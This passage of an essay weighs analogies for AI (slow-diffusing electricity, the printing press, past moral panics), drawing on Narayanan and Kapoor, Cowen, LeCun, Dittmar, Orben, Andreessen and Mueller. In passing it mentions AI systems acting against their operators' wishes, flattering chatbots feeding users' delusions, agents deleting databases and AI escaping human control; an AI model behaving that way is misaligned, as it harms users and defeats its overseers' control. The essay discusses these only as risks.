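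In May 2026 they distinguished more clearly between the pace of economic change and the risk of misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of slow economic change but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their reply to him, points out that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of adopting AI across an organisation. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

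Slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because some of a technology's harms need only a few users, even if its benefits may take decades of reorganisation. Electric wires could kill people in the 1880s, when electric motors drove less than 1% of factory machinery. Similarly, an AI system that acted against its operators' wishes could do harm before firms had redesigned their workflows. Slow diffusion helps by limiting the number of places where such a system is in charge of something important, but the rest of the protection has to come from controlling the system itself.

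### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Software tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone, including attackers, could download many of them, but defenders also made good use of them.

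They want the same kind of help with AI to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are often poorly defended. To guard against biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

They argue against the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting dangerous capabilities to a few actors. For nuclear weapons it has been enormously costly but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no such bottleneck, because the basic techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to license releases, restrict open models, and keep extending its powers as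 the technology advanced. Narayanan adds in the World Bank slides that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden when it eventually fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject every restriction. They describe voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time, and US export controls on chips as a modest one. If a few months are enough to repair the most exposed systems, a delay is valuable and the two policies support each other. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that past transitions were painful, with teenagers taking down major websites, and that the US government is not good at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. They would rather improve the government's ability to do this work than rely on emergency powers. People separately dispute whether resilience would be enough against the worst harms.

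### What "normal" leaves open

The guide of September 2025 was partly an attempt to clear up confusion over the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor did not mean that AI is mundane or that its effects are predictable. Cars and social media were normal technologies too, and few people foresaw their effects. The popularity of AI companions had already surprised most observers, as had cases of "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot appears to feed a user's delusions. Even if AI improved no further, what society would look like in three to five years was "anyone's guess". They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against.

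Unpredictability makes the job harder for governments, as they say themselves, because officials will have to react quickly to things nobody planned for. It also makes the comparison less reassuring, because if a technology's social effects are hard to foresee, it is also hard to know whether they will be manageable.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast. They had dismissed it as a kind of recency bias, but came to accept that it has a real cause. Someone who got the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and websites multiplied. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and each of them has to decide right away whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that this speeds up diffusion only slightly, since having access to a tool is different from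 reorganising one's work around it. Their critics think the whole process can go much faster. *AI 2027*, for example, describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

The original Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes only an estimated median outcome and gives no probabilities for others. People who worry about catastrophe mostly worry about outcomes far from the median. Someone could accept the whole forecast and still believe, as Lex Fridman told Pichai he did, that there is a 10% chance of AI destroying civilization.

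The biggest open question is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even then, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. They thought the field was nowhere close to it, but acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. By 2026 Narayanan was discussing such possibilities more prominently. The abstract of his May talk, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), opens by calling the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously". In the Seoul keynote he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. The list of the pair's essays in Narayanan and Kapoor,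 *At a glance*, includes "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", from August 2026.

Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would lead quickly to superintelligence. He told the Seoul audience that developing a medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and trials with thousands of patients, and that no amount of computing in a laboratory removes the need for this. That is a good reason to expect cures to arrive slowly, but a weaker reason to expect the same of harms, because deliberately making people ill does not require clinical trials.

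## AI as a new printing press

People who compare AI to the printing press often concede that the press helped to cause terrible wars, but say it was worth having anyway. Their argument depends on the judgment that making knowledge easier to get was worth the harm, and on the belief that societies which held printing back ended up worse off. Unlike the electricity comparison, it doesn't require AI to arrive slowly or do little damage. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley and Sam Altman mentioned only the benefits of the press.

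### "In a heartbeat"

The economist Tyler Cowen compared AI to the printing press on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions. He also links the press to the writings of Lenin and Hitler, Mao's Red Book, the Wars of Religion and the bloody seventeenth century, though he doubts that arguing about blame is useful. He says anyone redoing world history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat".

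Cowen also thinks nobody can foresee what AI will change, just as nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would change. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He argues that people who debate the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways in which a society holds together. He still favours work on alignment and has funded some of it. But he thinks the calm decades that Americans grew up in are ending whatever happens with AI, and he would rather the United States led than China.

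A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down, even if nobody can predict nuclear power's long-run effects on society. This is a good objection because whether people can control a particular kind of AI system is partly a question about how it works, which they can study without forecasting the next century. Cowen's agnosticism also weakens his expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

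Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the comparison in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that the press "made everybody smarter" and made possible the Enlightenment, science, democracy and the French and American revolutions. It also brought 200 years of religious conflict, he said, but he thought nobody today would call its overall effect negative. He added that the Ottoman Empire had banned printing in Arabic for 200 years. He had assumed that its rulers wanted to protect religious dogma, until Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told him that they were also protecting the calligraphers. LeCun asked who was now calling for regulation of AI to protect their jobs.

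Al Olama had told the story himself at a conference in November 2023. "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press," Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying.

By 2026 LeCun had left Meta, was promoting a project to build open AI models, and was using the comparison to argue against specific restrictions. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that at a Paris trade fair in June, he likened a US move to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models to a ban on the printing press. He added, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal and said the Catholic Church had also resisted the press. In a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he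 called limiting access to AI on security grounds "akin to medieval obscurantism".

### A friar and an abbot

The printing press had medieval critics. Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar and scribe in Venice, wrote that the pen was a virgin and the printing press a whore. In the early 1470s he appealed to the city's ruler to suppress printing, complaining that printers were drunken, ignorant foreigners who put scribes out of work, sold books full of errors and corrupted the young with cheap love poetry.

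Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim in Germany, was calmer. In *In Praise of Scribes*, which he wrote in 1492 and had printed, he urged monks to keep copying books by hand because the work kept them from idleness and brought them closer to scripture. He also thought parchment would last a thousand years and paper perhaps two hundred.

Trithemius was wrong about paper, since libraries still hold printed books from the fifteenth century. De Strata was right that scribes would lose work, and about many of the errors. But neither predicted that the press would help to split the Church, which mattered far more than Ovid or the durability of paper. Their record supports Cowen's view that people are bad at foreseeing the effects of such a technology. It shows that the people who worried did so about the wrong things, not that they had nothing to worry about.

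### What a press did for a city

Book prices fell by about two thirds between 1450 and 1500, but economists had found no evidence in productivity or income per person that this made Europe richer. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) instead tested whether the 205 cities he identified as having a press by 1500 later grew faster than similar cities without one. He used population as a proxy for prosperity because few cities have usable wage records.

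Before 1500, the cities with early presses had no significant advantage. Over the next hundred years they grew by an extra 0.19 log points, so a city with an early press ended the century about 21% larger than an otherwise similar city that began at the same size. The estimate allows for ports, rivers, universities, political capitals and other things that help cities grow. It implies that printing accounted for 18% of the growth of European cities in that century.

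Printers may have chosen cities that were already about to grow quickly. To rule this out, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where printing began and the method of casting metal type was a trade secret. Men who learned the method there carried it outwards, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, regardless of their prospects. After allowing for each city's other advantages, Dittmar used distance alone to predict how likely it was to have a press, then tested whether that prediction explained its growth. It did, and the estimated effect rose to 0.58 log points, or about 78%. Distance from Mainz had no significant connection with growth before printing, and the method gave no significant result when Dittmar measured distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead. However, the larger estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost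 no effect to a city three times the size.

The gains also came mostly in ports, where merchants could use printed manuals on arithmetic, currency exchange and bookkeeping, though that finding rests on only 16 ports with early presses. The advantage inland was small enough to be due to chance. Because more people died in cities than were born there, cities grew by attracting migrants, so some of the growth may reflect people moving towards the presses rather than new wealth. Dittmar's estimate of printing's share of the growth assumes that presses did not slow growth elsewhere, though he offers some evidence for that.

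### Luther, war and witches

In Germany, where printing began, cities with early presses grew less between 1500 and 1800 than cities without them. Dittmar connects their weak growth in the 1600s with the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), during which the output of German presses fell by roughly 80% and parts of the north-east lost as much as 30% of their people. He links the war itself to printing, because it was a conflict between Catholics and Protestants, and print had been critical in spreading the Protestant Reformation.

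Most people could not read, but print could still reach them. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) describes how travelling preachers and literate townspeople read Protestant pamphlets aloud in public, and how printers produced sheets of anti-papal pictures. A 2014 study by Jared Rubin, which also used distance from Mainz, found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. These presses predated Martin Luther's protest of 1517, so Protestant demand for books can't explain them. Print was still only one cause, since Venice and Paris were major printing cities and stayed Catholic.

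Printing also helped spread witch-hunting. European authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was centuries old by then, so it cannot explain why the large hunts began when they did. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) treats the hunts as the spread of a new idea that came with instructions for acting on it. The best-known source of the idea and the instructions was the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual from the 1480s in which the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer explained how to identify, interrogate and convict a witch.

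Doten-Snitker and colleagues compared the dates of witch trials in 553 Central European cities with the publication dates of witch-hunting manuals. Trials increased after new editions of the *Malleus*, and a city was also more likely to hold them after neighbouring cities had. The worst persecution came about a century after the first edition, so a printed manual was not enough to start it.

If printing gets credit for what readers did with scientific books, it should also take some of the blame for what they did with the *Malleus*. The press only made copies in both cases, so arguing that the harm was done by Kramer and the judges alone would also mean denying printing credit for the science.

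### The Ottoman ban

LeCun and Al Olama use the Ottoman Empire as an example of a society that suffered for rejecting the press. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, searched for the decrees and concluded that the available sources do not support the idea that sultans banned printing. *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, summarized Schwartz's article the month after the AI essay.

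The historian Ann Blair (2023), who had taught Schwartz, later retraced the search. Schwartz found two real decrees about printing, and neither banned it. In 1588 Murad III ordered officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic. In 1727 Ahmed III gave Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, permission to print in Istanbul. Schwartz traced the story of the ban to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet. Thevet offered no evidence for the story, and Blair considers him unreliable.

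Ottoman Muslims may still have been barred from printing. Coşgel and colleagues accept that nobody has produced the supposed ban, but they report that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so its absence proves little. Jews had a press in Istanbul by 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s, yet nobody in the city printed Turkish in Arabic script until Müteferrika did. His permit included a promise that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again, which suggests that something had been obstructing it. Coşgel and colleagues think the sultans restricted printing because they relied on religious scholars to persuade people to accept their rule and pay their taxes, and cheap books would have weakened the scholars' authority. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), a blog post that collects many of the original texts, also concludes that there was a ban in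 practice.

The part about the calligraphers has some support. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who was a prisoner among Ottoman soldiers in the late 1600s, wrote that the Turks did not print because they did not want to deprive Constantinople's copyists of a living. He put the number of copyists at 90,000. Marsigli is the best source for the motive Al Olama describes, but in the same passage he denied that printing was banned. Attitudes had changed by the early 1800s. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that calligraphers helped design the state press's books and that religious scholars edited them. These groups usually clashed with the press because they wanted a larger role in it.

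Printing barely caught on after the sultan allowed it. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates its real beginning in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions to the nineteenth century. If a ban had been the main obstacle, printing should have spread faster once it was permitted. This test is imperfect because Müteferrika's permit excluded books on Islamic law and theology, which probably had the most readers. But few people could read, and Schwartz objects to the assumption that print would have revolutionised Ottoman society if it had been allowed.

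Europe also restricted printing, though there were few rules in the first fifty years. The Church later published a list of forbidden books, and the French authorities executed publishers of Protestant books. The Church had been one of the first customers of the press, which it used to print indulgences, and it mostly resisted particular books. European authorities tried to control what people printed, while the Ottomans apparently kept most of their subjects from printing in their own script at all. That contrast is an argument against shutting a whole population out of AI, but it helps much less in deciding whether a government should keep a few of the most capable models from some users.

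### Who is asked to judge

Imperial troops sacked the printing city of Magdeburg in 1631 and killed most of its people. A survivor would not have readily accepted the printing press, and would not have been wrong about any facts. Luther's protest and the end of the Thirty Years War were 131 years apart, so several generations lived through the harms that Cowen and LeCun accept in exchange for later benefits. Cowen puts his question to people who enjoy those benefits and suffered none of the harms.

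Print also brought quick gains to some people while it harmed others, often in other places. Dittmar's port cities did well in the same century that religious conflict divided Germany.

Both readings of the printing press bear on AI. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future can accept a century of upheaval for the sake of science and democracy. Governments answer to people alive now, so they have reason to spend a good deal on making the upheaval shorter and milder. But people have to survive for there to be any long-term benefits, and Cowen set out to discuss the danger that AI might kill everyone. Even if the press was good for humanity, that doesn't show how likely this danger is.

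### Copying, composing and acting

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, makes a more neutral comparison. It classes large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), a coauthor, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing and sound recording did. A social technology condenses what many people know or want into something others can use. A market price does this for the costs and wishes of millions of buyers and sellers, though it loses most of the detail.

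On this account, a large model also reorganises what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants. Electricity and steam had cultural effects too, but not by reorganising what people had said, so Farrell and colleagues expect the important effects of AI to be different. Models might make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate about what is common in their training data. The companies that own them might also keep most of the gains at the expense of the people whose writing the models use.

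The comparison with the printing press isn't especially reassuring. Farrell and colleagues say that similar technologies in the past transformed societies "for good and ill", and that worries about misinformation were justified each time. Editors, peer review and libel law eventually tempered the effects of print, but only because people worked for a long time to establish them.

They are more dismissive of the idea that large models are becoming intelligent agents with their own goals, which they say distracts from the real problems. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, again call this idea a category error. But a social technology doesn't need goals to cause a disaster. Farrell and colleagues themselves give the example of central banks that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis by reducing the economy to a few key variables and paying little attention to housing.

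The comparison with print works well for a model that answers questions. It highlights the issue of who controls what people read, which is also the basis of LeCun's best argument for open models. He fears that a handful of American and Chinese companies will soon control everyone's access to information. The comparison works less well when the model writes something new. A press makes identical copies of a text that somebody wrote, so readers can discuss it, critics can reply, and a court can identify the author. A chatbot can write a different text for each reader, and often nobody else sees it. LeCun also grants that models can now produce new programs and theorems, which a press cannot do.

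AI resembles the printing press least when a company gives a model tools and lets it act. Print did harm only through people who read something and then chose to act on it. A judge who had read the *Malleus* could still refuse to hold a trial. When an AI agent sends the message, runs the program or moves the money itself, there may be no person in a position to refuse. Farrell and colleagues accept that more agent-like systems may come and call them a separate question, but companies already build agents out of large models. These agents can do damage, such as deleting a database, even if the underlying model is only a statistical summary of human writing.

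LeCun described something like this to Fridman shortly before he brought up the press. He said that with AI, everyone would be "the boss of a staff of super smart virtual people" who would do our bidding. They may, but neither the history of printing nor the history of factory motors helps us predict whether they will.

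## Fear of AI as the latest technology panic

Many people who think fear of AI is overblown would add it to a long list of fears about new technology. Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and the friar Filippo de Strata wanted Venice to suppress printing. Later critics objected to novels, radio, comic books, television and video games. The argument is about human nature rather than AI. They say people fear each new technology, get used to it, and later find the fear funny.

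The best-known version of this argument comes from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that people have met each important new technology with a moral panic, and named electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He described such a panic as a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He granted that many technologies had led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. But he thought panic exaggerates legitimate concerns and makes the serious ones harder to deal with. He believed there was a full-blown panic about AI.

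For evidence, Andreessen sent readers to Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings about the dangers of new things. A guest essay in Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, lists typewriters, radio, cars and air travel among its subjects, and notes that the site highlights the most breathless passages in yellow. Pessimists Archive says it aims to educate people about "the history of technophobia and moral panics", and calls looking back at old fears the best antidote to new ones. It is a campaign as well as an archive, since its supporting organisations back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". The site displays endorsements, including one from Andrew Ng, who wondered whether statements about human extinction from AI would end up there too.

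Some early warnings about computers now seem comical, but others are still taken seriously. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they might become the monster in control. Andreessen linked to the archive's article on the mathematician Norbert Wiener to show that the current panic about AI was not the first. Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Alignment researchers still quote that sentence because they have not solved the problem.

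### What a moral panic is

The British sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea of a moral panic in a 1972 book about the mods and rockers, two groups of young people whose seaside fights had alarmed Britain in the 1960s. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) quotes Cohen's definition, in which a condition, an event or a group of people "emerges to become defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present a stereotype of it. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it, and experts announce diagnoses and solutions. People forget some panics, but others lead to new laws.

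A technology panic, or technopanic, is a moral panic about a new technology. Alice Marwick, who studied the alarm over the social network MySpace, identified three features of a technopanic in 2008. It concerns a new medium, it treats young people's use of that medium as a kind of illness, and it leads to attempts to control young people or the companies that supply them. Thierer adds that some technopanics are about other concerns, such as privacy or security.

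### From radio to comic books and round again

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) proposes a four-stage cycle to explain why these panics keep coming back and why research does so little to settle them. The name comes from Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever.

In the first stage, society becomes worried. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, and children in those households listened for one to three hours a day. The director of the Child Study Association of America complained that no locks would keep this intruder out. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Preston wrote that many of them took in these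 dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Orben thinks such fears spread easily because people assume that a technology affects everyone in the same way and that society can do little to steer it. People also tend to connect the technology with other problems they see among the young.

Politicians enter in the second stage. They can win headlines by defending children against an industry, and blaming a new medium for delinquency is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. Senator Estes Kefauver made a name for himself by investigating comics in 1954. But politicians usually leave scientists to find the answers. That same year the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book that blamed comic books for many children's maladjustment, and Orben considers it instrumental in getting restrictive laws passed. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on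 video games and music lyrics.

In the third stage, scientists start again from nothing because they have no general theory of how media affect people. They first ask whether the new technology as a whole harms children in general, and after some years they find that the effect depends on the child, the content and the circumstances. Researchers were already looking at such differences for films in 1933 and for radio in 1941. They repeated the same steps with later media, and as early as 1951 one of them complained that "we seem to go through the same stages".

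The evidence comes too late to guide policy, and in the fourth stage the panic usually ends because people start worrying about a newer technology, as when parents' concern shifted from radio to television.

This last stage is a problem for anyone who uses the cycle as reassurance. If people stopped fearing radio because television distracted them, that doesn't show the fear was baseless. Preston was very probably wrong about radio, but the evidence for that has to come from what happened to the children.

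Orben writes that seriously harmful technologies may not exist yet but are only a matter of time. She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society has built so much around it that control is difficult, expensive and slow. She thinks it extreme to restrict a technology until its makers show that it is harmless, and would prefer faster research and early rules that officials monitor and revise. Someone who accepts her whole theory has a reason to act sooner and on less evidence, but Andreessen draws a different lesson from the same history.

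### Threat inflation

Adam Thierer is more suspicious of the people who raise the alarm. In a 2013 article, written when he was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, he breaks their case into three steps taken from the logician Douglas Walton: a situation is frightening, it will happen to you if you do a certain thing, and therefore you should not do that thing. In the argument over violent video games, the frightening situation is that children who play them become violent, and the conclusion is that nobody should let them play.

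Thierer finds four weak points in the argument that games make children violent and should therefore be banned. The evidence that games cause violence is disputed. A child's violence may have other causes, such as trouble at home. Children react differently to the same game. Even if some games affect some children, parents can screen the games or talk about them with their children, so a ban doesn't follow.

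Thierer considers threat inflation the most important rhetorical device in any technopanic. The term comes from the study of foreign policy, where Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall use it for elites' attempts to create concern "that goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Thierer's first example is cybersecurity, where people warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" to argue for comprehensive regulation. He prefers education, experiment and learning to cope, much as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) later applied the idea to AI and called 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for AI technopanics.

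A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking reasons in the same three steps as the appeals to fear that Thierer treats as fallacies, and the doctor's argument is good because its premises are true. Thierer's four checks are therefore useful mainly for testing premises, and some apply to AI better than others. The doubt about evidence applies fully, since no AI has caused a catastrophe. The search for milder remedies also applies. Differences in how individuals react matter a great deal for teenagers using chatbots, but hardly at all for a system that might kill everyone.

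### What people did not grow up with

In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, the psychologists John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler tested their suspicion that the fear keeps moving on to the next thing because adults distrust whatever was missing from their own childhoods. They began in November 2019 by asking 202 Americans, recruited online, what was causing the decline of today's youth. They then drew up a list of 24 technologies and social changes from the answers and from historical complaints.

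The next month they showed the list twice to 1,500 US adults, a sample that matched the national population in age, education, income and several other respects. On one showing, people ticked everything they had had or experienced while growing up, and on the other, everything they believed was contributing to the decline of the young. In general, more people blamed the more recent inventions. About 73% blamed social media, 59% the internet and 31% television, but only 5% blamed radio, 2% novels and 1% ballroom dancing, all of which had caused alarm in the past.

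The main analysis compared each person's answers with their own other answers, so people who disapproved of everything could not distort the result. On average, people were 56% more likely to blame an item if they had not grown up with it.

The effect is smaller than that figure makes it seem. The figure corresponds to a gap of roughly nine percentage points, which shrank to about four once the analysis accounted for some items worrying everyone more than others. For example, 74% of people who had not grown up with social media thought it was corrupting the young, but so did 66% of those who had. Lack of experience can therefore explain only a small part of this fear.

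The link between experience and tolerance was also slightly stronger among people who answered the question about their own childhood first. Protzko and Schooler suggest that remembering what they grew up with may calm people's fears. They acknowledge that their evidence is largely correlational, and people who already liked a technology were probably more likely to take it up. The survey also told people that children appear to be in decline before asking them why. The psychologists don't think this affected the link with experience, but it may well have encouraged people to blame something.

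AI was not on the study's list in 2019, and no adult today grew up with a chatbot. The study is therefore a reason to slightly discount adults' feelings about chatbots and children. Protzko and Schooler warn that it need not allay fears about any particular technology. They measured who was worried and did not test whether the worry was justified. Growing up with something might correct an exaggerated fear of it, or might make people careless about a real danger. Only 4% of the sample thought driving was corrupting the young, which is a sensible answer to a question about morals, but car crashes are a leading cause of death among American teenagers.

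### Out of proportion to what?

People who call fear of AI a moral panic mean that it is out of proportion to the danger. Cohen's sequence of events doesn't establish that, because newspapers can caricature and bishops can denounce a threat that is real. Judging alarm to be disproportionate requires at least a rough idea of how big the danger is. The concept of threat inflation has the same problem, because it compares alarm with the findings of a disinterested analysis, and no analysis of the risk of extinction from AI is generally accepted.

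*AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (Picardo, 2026) applies Cohen's model of moral panics to AI in the classroom. José Picardo, a consultant who advises British schools, thinks schools have probably reached the stage at which rules go further than the evidence supports, but he also says the true size of the harm is still unknown. He advises schools to write policies about honesty, effort and who does the thinking, without naming products, because the policies will outlast the panic. This seems a good way to handle a danger of unknown size when mistakes are easy to correct.

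Picardo also remarks that, unusually, the people building AI are among the most vocal in raising the alarm about it. This doesn't fit well with research on moral panics. Orben reports that critics in a moral panic tend to think they are immune to the harm they describe. Preston, a pediatrician, worried about what crime dramas did to children. But people who fear extinction from AI expect to die along with everyone else, and some of them run the companies that make it.

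Andreessen's explanation borrows from an economic account of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" made fortunes from the ban. In AI, he says, the bootleggers are chief executives who hope that regulation will protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He adds that bootleggers generally get what they want, even when the Baptists are right. This may well explain why some executives ask for rules. Andreessen has interests too, since his firm invests in start-ups, but he says himself that people's arguments deserve an answer whatever their motives.

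Andreessen answers the fear of extinction by saying that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". Past panics about bicycles and other technologies can't support this claim, because it is about AI itself. The claim is also weaker than it looks, because a chess program isn't alive either, yet it pursues checkmate well enough to beat anyone who built it. Andreessen challenges people who fear AI much more effectively when he asks for a testable hypothesis and some way of knowing when AI is entering a danger zone.

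In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would have bad outcomes and, if so, where those people are in Pessimists Archive. Such people are easy to find elsewhere. Automobiles are on Andreessen's own list of panics, and cars now kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Socrates was probably right that people who can write things down memorise less, although few of us would give up writing to remember more. About 40% of the people in Protzko and Schooler's survey blamed nicotine vaporizers, which are new and unfamiliar to most adults but also deliver an addictive drug. Past critics were often wrong about which harm mattered, or failed to see that the benefits would outweigh it. A collection that presents them all as examples of fear of the new doesn't help readers tell which critics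 had a point.

### Predictions of doom

Andreessen's phrase about destroying "the world, or society, or both" combines two arguments that are better considered separately. The first is that people panic about how new media affect the young. The second is that predictions of doom always fail, and the examples given for it are mostly about famine and war.

James Lewis makes the second argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation. He calls the idea that AI threatens human existence nonsense, the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964, he writes, the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic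 would quickly kill tens of millions of people, but Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years.

Covid is an odd choice for a list of false alarms. Countries reported seven million deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis suggests.

Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he calls the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks people learned from them to imagine science ending the world, and that later fears, including those about AI, copy the pattern. This history is plausible, but he accepts that one technology could cause such a catastrophe, and a list of failed predictions can't rule out a second. He would have to explain why AI belongs with the population scare rather than with nuclear weapons, but he mostly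 assumes it does and asks why anyone would think otherwise.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) doesn't make Lewis's exception. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* traces failed predictions of catastrophe from the First World War to AI. A British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war, adding, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." The Cold War then ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller thinks that alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI.

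Mueller notes that the new alarmists are more careful than Morgenthau. They give AI perhaps a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade, so if everyone is still here in ten years, he jokes, they can announce that they were "90 percent right". Nobody can check a single 10% forecast by waiting to see what happens. The same is true of a 1% forecast, and of Mueller's apparent confidence that the risk is negligible. Forecasters can test themselves on nearer questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, but success there would be only indirect evidence about the risk of extinction.

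Mueller also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his article. If restraint helped prevent nuclear war, some of the people he calls alarmists may have helped bring about that restraint. Similarly, Lewis's age of famine failed to arrive partly because plant breeders developed far higher-yielding wheat and rice.

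The two arguments need different evidence because the fears have different causes. Preston thought that crime dramas made children nervous and disturbed their sleep, but did not suggest that radio would end civilisation. Protzko and Schooler's explanation fits that sort of fear, but it can't account for the fear of famine, which was already familiar in 1964. Morgenthau's readers weren't worried about the morals of the young either. An argument that adults exaggerate the harm chatbots do to teenagers may be right without bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control. Whether a run of failed doom predictions has any statistical value is a separate question.

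Both arguments were common in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI leaders "owe it to humanity to try" to slow down. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, described the alarm as a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism" (end-times religion and hatred of machines). He also accused the industry of using scare stories to attract attention and investment. Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, made a similar accusation and suspected Elon Musk, who was also calling for a slowdown, of wanting rules that would hurt competitors.

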